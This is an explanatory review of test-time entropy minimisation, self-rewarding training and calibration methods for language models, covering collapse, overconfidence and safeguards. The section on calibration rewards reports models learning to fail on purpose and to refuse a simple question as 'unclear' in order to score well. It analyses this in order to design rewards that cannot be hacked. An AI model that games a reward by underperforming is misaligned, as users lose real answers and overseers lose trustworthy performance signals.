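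### How much depends on the starting model

The usual condition for entropy minimisation to be informative is that confidence must track correctness. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the model must already give useful probability to good solutions.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B does not meet the usual condition. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that its growing certainty tended to favour wrong answers. One-shot entropy minimisation raised its accuracy by less than a percentage point. When He and colleagues trained it on its own majority votes, it collapsed by step 40, whereas a much smaller Qwen2.5 model did not collapse until about step 200.

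Further training on worked solutions can help. In the same experiments, more than 80% of the rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had this training, agreed with the true answers throughout. But the same model collapsed within 100 steps in the programming study. The two studies used different rewards and different tasks, and either could explain the different results.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found large differences between models. With rewards derived from the model's own outputs, Qwen models could improve on mathematics and science, which their pretraining had covered well, but not on unfamiliar graph puzzles. Llama models could not improve. A 3-billion-parameter Llama base model did improve after further training on mathematical text followed by fine-tuning on explicit reasoning, but fine-tuning on final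 solutions alone was not enough. The models that failed often reached correct answers through steps that didn't support them, which makes confidence a poor guide to correctness.

### Small training sets

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, keeping training at 600 steps. With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable. With 512 or more, the majority-vote reward rose while correctness fell. They repeated the 32-, 128- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds. None of the 32-problem runs collapsed, and all of the 512-problem runs did.

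Heavy training on individual problems can't explain this difference, because the model trained far more on each problem in the stable runs. Each step used 32 problems, so the model made 600 passes through the 32-problem set but fewer than 38 through the 512-problem set. Its answers to each of the 32 problems soon matched almost completely, but its accuracy on other problems held up.

Their explanation is that a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour locally, while a large set shifts it as a whole. As evidence, they report a KL divergence from the original model of 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512. These figures are probably averages per token, because raising the majority answer's probability from 0.5 to nearly 1 would require a divergence of at least 0.69 nats over a whole answer.

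Training on the test problems themselves can also work when the set is small. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without their answers, accuracy rose and then levelled off, both on those problems and on AIME 2024. Jin and colleagues tried the same approach with 279 programming problems, a number between the stable and unstable sizes in mathematics. Accuracy declined more slowly than with their full training set, but under self-certainty it still fell from 16% to 10%.

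### Gains from training on wrong answers

Training on a small set of problems can help even when the model's answers to them are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the most common of 64 sampled answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the most common answer was still wrong on every problem, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

They then trained separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. Each time, two unseen problems, 76 and 131, changed from wrong to right. Both had done so in the earlier 25-problem experiment. Sharpening was therefore already known to help on them, so the result shows that its effects can spread between problems, but not how often the spread is beneficial. Problem 420, which sharpening had changed from right to wrong, would have been an informative addition.

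Training on wrong answers can help because an update that strengthens one answer can also make the model less erratic, or more consistent in how it lays out a solution, on every problem. On problems where the model already leans towards a good solution, this general effect can outweigh the harm from the wrong answers.

### Collapse through shared weights

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for why more problems make collapse more likely. Take N problems that each have two possible answers, plus and minus. The model's preference for plus on problem i is a logit

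zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here uᵢ affects only problem i, v affects every problem, and λ sets the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could stand for any tendency that shifts all answers in the same direction, such as a bias toward a particular number.

Training on majority votes pushes each problem towards the answer it already favours. With three sampled answers per problem, the average push is

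F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of plus. F is positive when the model favours plus and negative when it favours minus. Each uᵢ changes only when its own problem comes up, so it receives 1/N of the training, while v changes at every step.

If half the problems favour plus and half favour minus, their pushes on v cancel. Random sampling soon tips v slightly towards one answer, say plus. While the model is undecided on most problems, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79, this tilt strengthens the push from the plus problems and weakens the push from the minus problems, so v moves further towards plus. Once the model is more certain than that, the same formula reduces the imbalance.

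The outcome is therefore a race. Either the individual problems become certain first and keep their own answers, or v grows large enough to pull them all to one side. Adding problems slows the individual changes without slowing v. The critical number of problems is approximately

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain.

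In one set of simulations, with λ set to 0.1 and each problem's favoured answer starting at a probability of about 0.62, the critical number was about 536. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% below that number. Above it, the majority-vote reward rose almost to 1 while accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. The critical number is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found, but this is not evidence for the theory, since a different λ would have changed the critical number.

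Better evidence comes from a small transformer that Ding trained to judge which half of a six-digit input has the larger sum. In one version, swapping the two halves always reverses the output, so no change to the weights can push every answer the same way. That version never collapsed, but adding an adjustable bias shared by all inputs brought the collapse back, and a stronger bias made it more frequent.

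The theory hasn't been tested on a pretrained language model, and its forecasts for the small transformer were poor. Simulations based on measurements from before training predicted the usual outcome in 71% of cases, which was no better than always predicting collapse. One network with almost no risk of collapse under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The theory also covers only final answers under majority voting, so it doesn't account for the short and repetitive texts that other rewards produce.

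Ding also describes a helpful form of coupling, in which sharpening the model's answer to one problem makes it more certain of its existing answers to the others. This protects against collapse because the problems leave the undecided range sooner. It may also explain how training on wrong answers improved accuracy elsewhere.

### Earlier experience with image classifiers

Lowering entropy on test data was an established technique for image classifiers before anyone applied it to language models. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used it for classifiers that meet blurred, noisy or otherwise unfamiliar images. Such networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal x as follows:

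x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Tent recalculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ from each batch of test images, then takes a gradient step on γ and β to lower the average entropy of the predictions. Together, γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small, artificially corrupted images, the unadapted classifier misclassified 40.8% of the images at the highest severity. Recalculating μ and σ cut the error to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from a step that does not use confidence. Similarly, prompts and placeholders account for much of the gain in the language-model experiments. On a harder task, moving from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent increased the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

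Wang and colleagues also noted that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by giving all the probability to the class that is already most probable. They prevented this by sharing γ and β across a batch of images. Methods that optimise a separate vector for each question lack this protection.

The original explanation for Tent's success was that confident predictions are more often right, so strengthening them should help. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* by removing every image that the classifier initially got right, adapting the network to the rest, and measuring accuracy on a separate set. Accuracy rose by 10.50 percentage points, compared with 12.38 when they removed nothing. The network improved without any initially correct predictions to strengthen, just as the language model improved after training on 32 wrong majorities.

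Press and colleagues explain the early success and later failure through embeddings, the vectors the network computes just before classifying images. Lowering entropy pulls the embeddings of test images into tighter clusters. At first, these clusters stay close to where the network placed training images of the same classes, so the final layer classifies them correctly. As optimisation continues, the clusters remain tight but drift away, and accuracy falls. In the later phase, larger drift was associated with larger losses of accuracy (correlation −0.79). The number of steps before the decline began varied with the data.

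Confidence becomes misleading as the model adapts. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, applied Tent to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise and measured expected calibration error as the classifier adapted. The error rose steadily to three times its starting value. The type of corruption never changed during the test, so the updates must have caused the rise. Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, found that accuracy on images with artificial snow rose briefly and then fell until the classifier collapsed to a trivial solution. Adapting only to the images with the lowest entropy did not prevent the collapse.

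### What carries over to a temporary vector

The collapse over hundreds of problems probably wouldn't happen with a frozen model and a fresh vector for each question. Ding's account is that collapse requires something shared across many problems that keeps changing as training moves from one to the next. The experiments with small training sets also suggest this, since 600 passes over 32 problems did not damage the model's other answers.

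The risk of lasting damage doesn't carry over to a frozen model either, because discarding the vector restores the original exactly. Jin and colleagues tried to repair models whose weights had been trained on self-certainty by switching to a reward for passing software tests. When they switched at step 50, accuracy recovered to 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from using that reward throughout. It reached only 12.0% when they switched at step 105.

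The main version of Test-Time Steering Vectors is an exception, because all the test questions share one prefix and could influence one another through it, as they do in training.

Sharing also has benefits that a separate vector loses. When the model trained on wrong answers, the improvements appeared on other problems. A temporary vector is used for only one problem, so if the optimisation strengthens a wrong leading answer, no improvement elsewhere offsets the harm. This may be one reason Test-Time Steering Vectors gained far more from a shared prefix than from separate ones.

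The incentives in the formulas apply during generation only where the score depends on text whose length can change. Test-Time Steering Vectors lower the average entropy of the generated tokens, so repetition could improve their score as it does in training. The likelihood term in ∇-Reasoner favours short continuations, though the reward model can reject them. EM-INF optimises one token at a time, and LTPO scores a fixed number of placeholders before the answer exists, so neither can raise its score by making the answer shorter or more repetitive.

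The number of training steps before collapse doesn't carry over directly to optimisation during generation. A training step changes billions of weights very slightly, while a few steps of EM-INF can turn a 60/40 choice into a near certainty. LTPO's limit of 20 steps is therefore not safer just because it is far below 1,000. Even in training, one-shot entropy minimisation passed its peak after about 10 steps.

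Overconfidence is the finding most likely to carry over to optimising logits or latent thoughts, because it can arise without shared weights or long training. In the 25-problem experiment, optimising on a single problem was enough to make the model more certain of wrong answers. The closest comparison is test-time prompt tuning of a frozen image classifier, which also made calibration much worse while slightly raising average accuracy.

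## Safeguards that have been tested

Researchers have tried to limit overconfidence by restricting how far the optimisation can go, changing the score it optimises, training the model's confidence directly, and checking answers with outside tools. They tested most of these safeguards on methods related to EM-INF and LTPO rather than on those two, so any claim about how well the results transfer is partly guesswork.

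### Keeping hidden states near their normal values

Gradient steps can push a hidden state outside the range that ordinary text produces. The model may then write incoherent text, and the score may no longer measure what it measures for ordinary states. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point. Researchers call this a prior term because it expresses an assumption about which states are plausible, made before the optimisation. ∇-Reasoner's likelihood term serves a similar purpose for text.

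Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, used a prior term to get base models to reason step by step instead of answering immediately. They first trained a small classifier, f, to distinguish the hidden states of step-by-step answers from those of direct answers. Whenever f gives a token's state h a score below 0.5, the program updates the state:

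h → h + α [∇ log f(h) − λ(h − h₀)] + √α × noise

Here h₀ is the original state, λ is the weight of the prior, and each entry of the noise is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The step size α starts below 0.1 and shrinks as f approaches its target of 0.9. The loop ends when f passes the target or after 200 steps. The score measures whether a state looks like reasoning, so it doesn't measure confidence or test correctness.

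On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 11.3% with greedy decoding, 15.9% with the best of five simpler ways of editing its hidden states, and 17.2% with this method. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, Gemma-7B's score rose from 30.6% to 45.1%.

The evidence for the prior itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 5 and got the best accuracy at around 0.01. At that value, each step pulls the state at most 0.09% of the way back to h₀, so even 200 steps would undo only about 16% of a displacement. They also found that the states travelled nearly the same distance for all values of λ up to 0.1. Larger values kept the states closer to their starting points, but language quality reportedly fell as λ grew, even though the prior is meant to preserve it.

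The stopping rule and the shrinking steps may matter more. Raising the classifier target from 0.5 to 0.99 improved Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 13.6% to 18.5%. Perplexity, which rises as the model assigns a text lower probability, increased only from 5.32 to 5.65. In the same test, a target of 0.9 gave 18.2%, but the main results list 17.2% for what seem to be the same settings. This one-point difference is almost as large as the method's lead over the best alternative.

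Even a prior that works as intended only limits how far optimisation moves from the original state. If that state leads to a wrong answer, staying close to it preserves the mistake. In LTPO, the penalty would also have to apply to the random noise, which moves the vectors much further than the updates do.

### Replacing confidence with a correctness classifier

If confidence is a poor guide to correctness, a program can instead use a score trained on correct and incorrect answers. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) did this for Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same block of layers 32 times before it writes. Each pass produces a "latent thought", and the first pass starts from random noise, so repeated runs on one question can end in different answers. They trained a classifier to predict from the sequence of latent thoughts whether the answer would be correct.

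The method takes no gradient steps. It samples a set of sequences, gives each a classifier score r, then draws from the set at random and accepts a draw with probability

exp((r − r_max) / β)

where r_max is the highest score in the set. Suppose the best score is 0.9 and β is 0.3. The program always accepts the best sequence when it comes up, and accepts one that scores 0.6 about 37% of the time. As β approaches zero, the method turns into best-of-N selection. Du and colleagues advise against that because the classifier makes mistakes, and always taking the top score favours sequences that it overrates.

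They also applied the method to ordinary language models by treating the hidden states of successive layers as latent thoughts. In the table, MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems, and SVAMP is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | One ordinary answer | Majority vote | Latent Thinking Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B, GSM8K | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
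| Huginn-3.5B, SVAMP | 51.7% | 51.1% | 53.8% |
| Huginn-3.5B, MBPP | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |
| Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 30.6% | 41.7% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 36.8% | 52.9% | 56.5% |

On SVAMP, a randomly chosen correct sequence almost always outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one, yet selection added only two points. One possible reason is that the comparison pools sequences from different problems, so the classifier can do well by separating easy problems from hard ones. Another is that Huginn rarely produces both right and wrong answers to the same problem, which would leave little to select from. Either way, a score that classifies sequences almost perfectly across a benchmark may not be able to choose between two answers to the same problem.

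The classifier also makes errors, especially on unfamiliar material. One trained on commonsense questions still improved results in mathematics, but Du and colleagues don't claim that the classifiers transfer to every task. Their method only uses the classifier to choose among sequences that the model produced by itself. Using it as the target of gradient ascent would be riskier, since a gradient method could find states that score well because they are unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

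### Replacing confidence with reconstruction of the question

A latent vector might lose part of the question, such as the condition that a number must be positive, and nobody reading the vector would notice. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, address this failure with a method called ReLAT:

1. The model reads the question and produces 16 latent vectors. Each is an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities.
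2. The model predicts the question's own tokens from these vectors, one at a time.
3. A gradient step lowers the loss L = −Σ log p(question token | latent vectors, earlier question tokens).
4. After 16 such steps, the model answers the original question.

The steps change small temporary matrices that the program adds to the weights and discards after each question, so the model isn't strictly frozen. Like SLOT, which fits its vector to the prompt, ReLAT doesn't reward confidence as such, because a confident prediction of the wrong token raises the loss.

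The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B. COME is the cautious form of entropy minimisation first tested on image classifiers, and MBPP+ is a version of MBPP with extra tests.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MBPP+ | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46.7% | 64.8% | 39.9% |
| COME | 53.3% | 75.0% | 45.5% |
| ReLAT | 63.3% | 76.7% | 48.0% |

ReLAT leads on all three benchmarks, but entropy minimisation gets most of the same gain on the programming problems. The ten-point gap on AIME amounts to three problems. A control that reconstructs the question without passing it through the latent vectors scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 40.4% on GPQA-Diamond, so extra training on the question's text doesn't explain the gains.

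ReLAT's best-known result, a rise from 50.0% to 73.3% on AIME 2024, depends on the learning rate. The model solved 22 of the 30 problems at a rate of 0.00002, 19 at 0.00001, 18 at 0.00005 and 16 at 0.0001, compared with 15 without adaptation. The reported 73.3% matches the score at the rate that did best on the test problems themselves. ReLAT also took 1,168 seconds per problem, compared with 434 for ordinary decoding.

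Optimising for reconstruction introduces a different error from optimising for confidence. Vectors that copied the question would score perfectly without containing any reasoning, and a model can retain every condition in a problem and still solve it incorrectly. In the published algorithm, the model doesn't take the latent vectors as input when it generates the final answer, so the vectors being scored affect the answer only through the changed weights. Yuan and colleagues say that reconstruction doesn't guarantee correctness, and suggest combining it with answer verification or tools.

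### Training confidence to match agreement

Another approach keeps the search for better answers but tries to make the model's confidence match its accuracy. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) first tested models without this safeguard, which some of the same researchers had trained without labels for an earlier paper. Average token probability was higher after training to lower entropy in all 15 combinations of three models and five mathematics benchmarks, but accuracy did not always improve. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average confidence on MATH-500 rose from 0.87 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 35.2% to 31.0%.

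Their method, Test-Time Calibration Learning, updates the weights on a whole set of unlabelled questions. The model writes 32 answers to each question and states a confidence between 0 and 1 with each. Training then uses two rewards:

- **For the answer:** 1 if it matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise.
- **For the stated confidence c:** −(c − q)², where q is the share of the 32 answers that agree with this one.

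If 20 of the 32 agree, q is 0.625, and a stated confidence of 0.95 receives a reward of −0.106. The first reward affects only the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and the second affects only the tokens of the stated number.

The two rewards can still reinforce each other. The first makes the answers agree more often, which raises q and therefore the level of confidence that the second reward encourages. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 in this way and show four problems where the answers converged on a wrong solution while average confidence rose towards 1. A model in that state earns almost the maximum from both rewards on a question it always gets wrong. They chose the four problems to illustrate the failure, so these examples don't show how common it is.

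Their remedy is a target cache. It stores each question's answer shares from before training and uses those as the targets. After every pass through the questions, the stored shares move slightly towards the new ones:

stored share → 0.99 × stored share + 0.01 × new share

Training on AIME lasts 40 passes. If a wrong answer's share rose from 0.25 to 1 during the first pass, its confidence target would also jump to 1 without the cache. With the cache, the target would still be only about 0.5 in the last pass. But the cache also determines which answer earns the first reward, and that remains the answer that was most common at the start. The cache therefore limits the model's confidence in a wrong majority answer but doesn't make the model any less likely to give it.

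| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 80.6% | 86.6% | 0.155 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 20.4% | 28.3% | 0.739 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 9.6% | 10.1% | 0.831 | 0.367 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 36.9% | 50.2% | 0.451 | 0.335 |

The improvement in mathematics is large. On AIME 2024, average stated confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.33, close to the accuracy of 28%. The fractional target seems essential. When Zhang and colleagues used a target of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, accuracy on AIME 2024 was similar, at 26.7%, but the calibration error was 0.595.

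The two factual benchmarks, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, show the weakness of the approach, which is that a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. A theorem in the paper shows that the method's confidence objective differs from the ideal one by at most 2ε, where ε is the average gap between an answer's share and its true chance of being correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Each answer's share is off by 0.6, so the bound is 1.2. Both objectives lie between 0 and 1 and can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing on a question like this, where the safeguard matters most.

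This method trains the confidence number that a model states, and that training cannot be applied to a temporary vector. A user of a frozen model could still borrow the idea by sampling answers before any optimisation and reporting the share that agree with the optimised answer. A low share would at least flag cases where LTPO produces an answer that the original model almost never gives.

### How a calibration reward can fail

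Rewarding calibration gives a model a new score to exploit, because a model that always fails and always states a confidence of zero is perfectly calibrated. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence before answering, with the share of correct answers as the target. In one experiment, they trained first for accuracy and then for calibration alone. During the second stage, the confidence reward rose and response length collapsed. When asked to evaluate a simple fraction of sines and cosines given tan α = 2, the model stated a confidence of 0.005 and declined to answer, saying the instruction was "unclear".

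Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards create this incentive. A reward scheme gives one reward for a right answer and another for a wrong one, and both depend on the stated confidence c. The table shows four schemes and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after training with each. BigMath is a mathematics dataset. The HotpotQA questions come with source texts, two of which the researchers removed at random.

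| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | BigMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.03% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 95.3% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 95.3% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

The expected rewards explain the pattern. Under the scheme in the second row, a model that answers correctly with probability p and honestly states c = p gets an average reward of −p(1 − p), which is negative unless p is 0 or 1. A deliberately wrong answer with c = 0 gets a reward of 0, so the model learns to fail. In the third row, the expected reward for honesty is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so failing on purpose gives a higher reward only on hard questions. The HotpotQA results fit this, since accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. In the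 last row, the expected reward for honesty is p², which is higher than the reward for failing whenever p is above 0 and rises with the model's chance of being right.

Tan and colleagues call a scheme like the last one non-hackable. In such a scheme, honest confidence must earn the highest expected reward, and that reward must rise with the chance of a correct answer. They also require higher confidence to earn more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee good training, however. Another scheme that meets them all reached only 33.1% on the easy part of DeepMath, a harder mathematics dataset, compared with 53.1% for rewarding correctness alone.

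Li and colleagues instead train accuracy and calibration together and apply each reward only to its own tokens, as Test-Time Calibration Learning does. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this gave a calibration error of 0.10 in mathematics, compared with 0.52 for the original model's stated confidence. Accuracy was slightly lower than with accuracy-only training in eight of nine comparisons.

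Both studies computed rewards from true answers. If a majority vote replaces those answers at test time, the model learns to predict agreement with the majority instead of correctness, even under a non-hackable reward scheme.

### Checking answers outside the model

All the scores above come from the model's own outputs or hidden states. For some questions, a separate program can check the answer. LTPO wrongly gave 120 as the least multiple of 30 with only the digits 0 and 2. A few lines of code would have rejected 120 because it contains a 1, and testing the multiples in order would have found the correct answer, 2220, at the 74th.

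The natural way to check a program is to run it on test inputs. A wrong program can still pass if the tests miss the inputs on which it fails, and this becomes more likely when an optimiser tries many programs and keeps whichever passes. Some tests should therefore be kept out of the search and used only for a final check. A proof checker, such as the one for the formal language Lean, is stricter because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. But someone has to translate the question into the formal language first, and if the translation is wrong, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

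LatentSeek gained more than twice as much with a perfect checker as it did when the model graded its own answers. Real checkers are imperfect, so the difference is best read as an upper limit on what better checking could add to that method.

Many questions have no such check. Li and colleagues list open-ended questions, summaries and dialogue as areas where correctness is ambiguous or impossible to verify automatically. Word problems can be only partly checked. In ∇-Reasoner's example about the profit on a house, the first attempt mistook the increase in value for the new value, an error that a calculator would not have detected.

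### Checks a user can run

Anyone considering one of these methods can test it on a few hundred questions with known answers, similar to the questions it will be used on. The user should choose the learning rate, number of steps and other settings on a separate set of questions.

The full method can be compared with simpler versions, and if one of them does as well, the gradient isn't contributing anything. One control keeps the prompt and the placeholder tokens but never optimises them. On some benchmarks, this accounts for nearly all of LTPO's gain. A second control moves the vectors in random directions, with the same step length, number of attempts and rule for picking the final answer as the full method. GradCuit's random version recovered more than half of its gain over ordinary prompting, even with much shorter steps.

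**Plotting accuracy and average confidence against the number of steps** can show when extra steps stop improving the answers. The program can save the vectors after, say, 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps and let the model answer from each. Both measures then go on the same chart, as Zhang and colleagues do for their training runs. If confidence keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off or begun to fall, the extra steps are only adding confidence.

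**Calibration can be measured before and after optimisation.** Agreement among repeated answers can serve as the measure of confidence, because the method doesn't optimise it directly. Small test sets can bias the calibration error upwards, because each bin may hold few questions. If a bin contains three questions at a confidence of 0.5, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.25 even for a perfectly calibrated model. Zhang and colleagues sample eight answers per question on small benchmarks, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the noise from having few questions.

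Accuracy shows only the method's net effect, so the user needs to count the right answers it turns wrong separately from the wrong answers it corrects. Even if none of 300 right answers turns wrong, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1%.

Further analysis of the answers that optimisation changed from right to wrong should start with their confidence after optimisation. If it is as high as for the answers that stayed right, a rule that sends low-confidence answers to a person for review will miss them.
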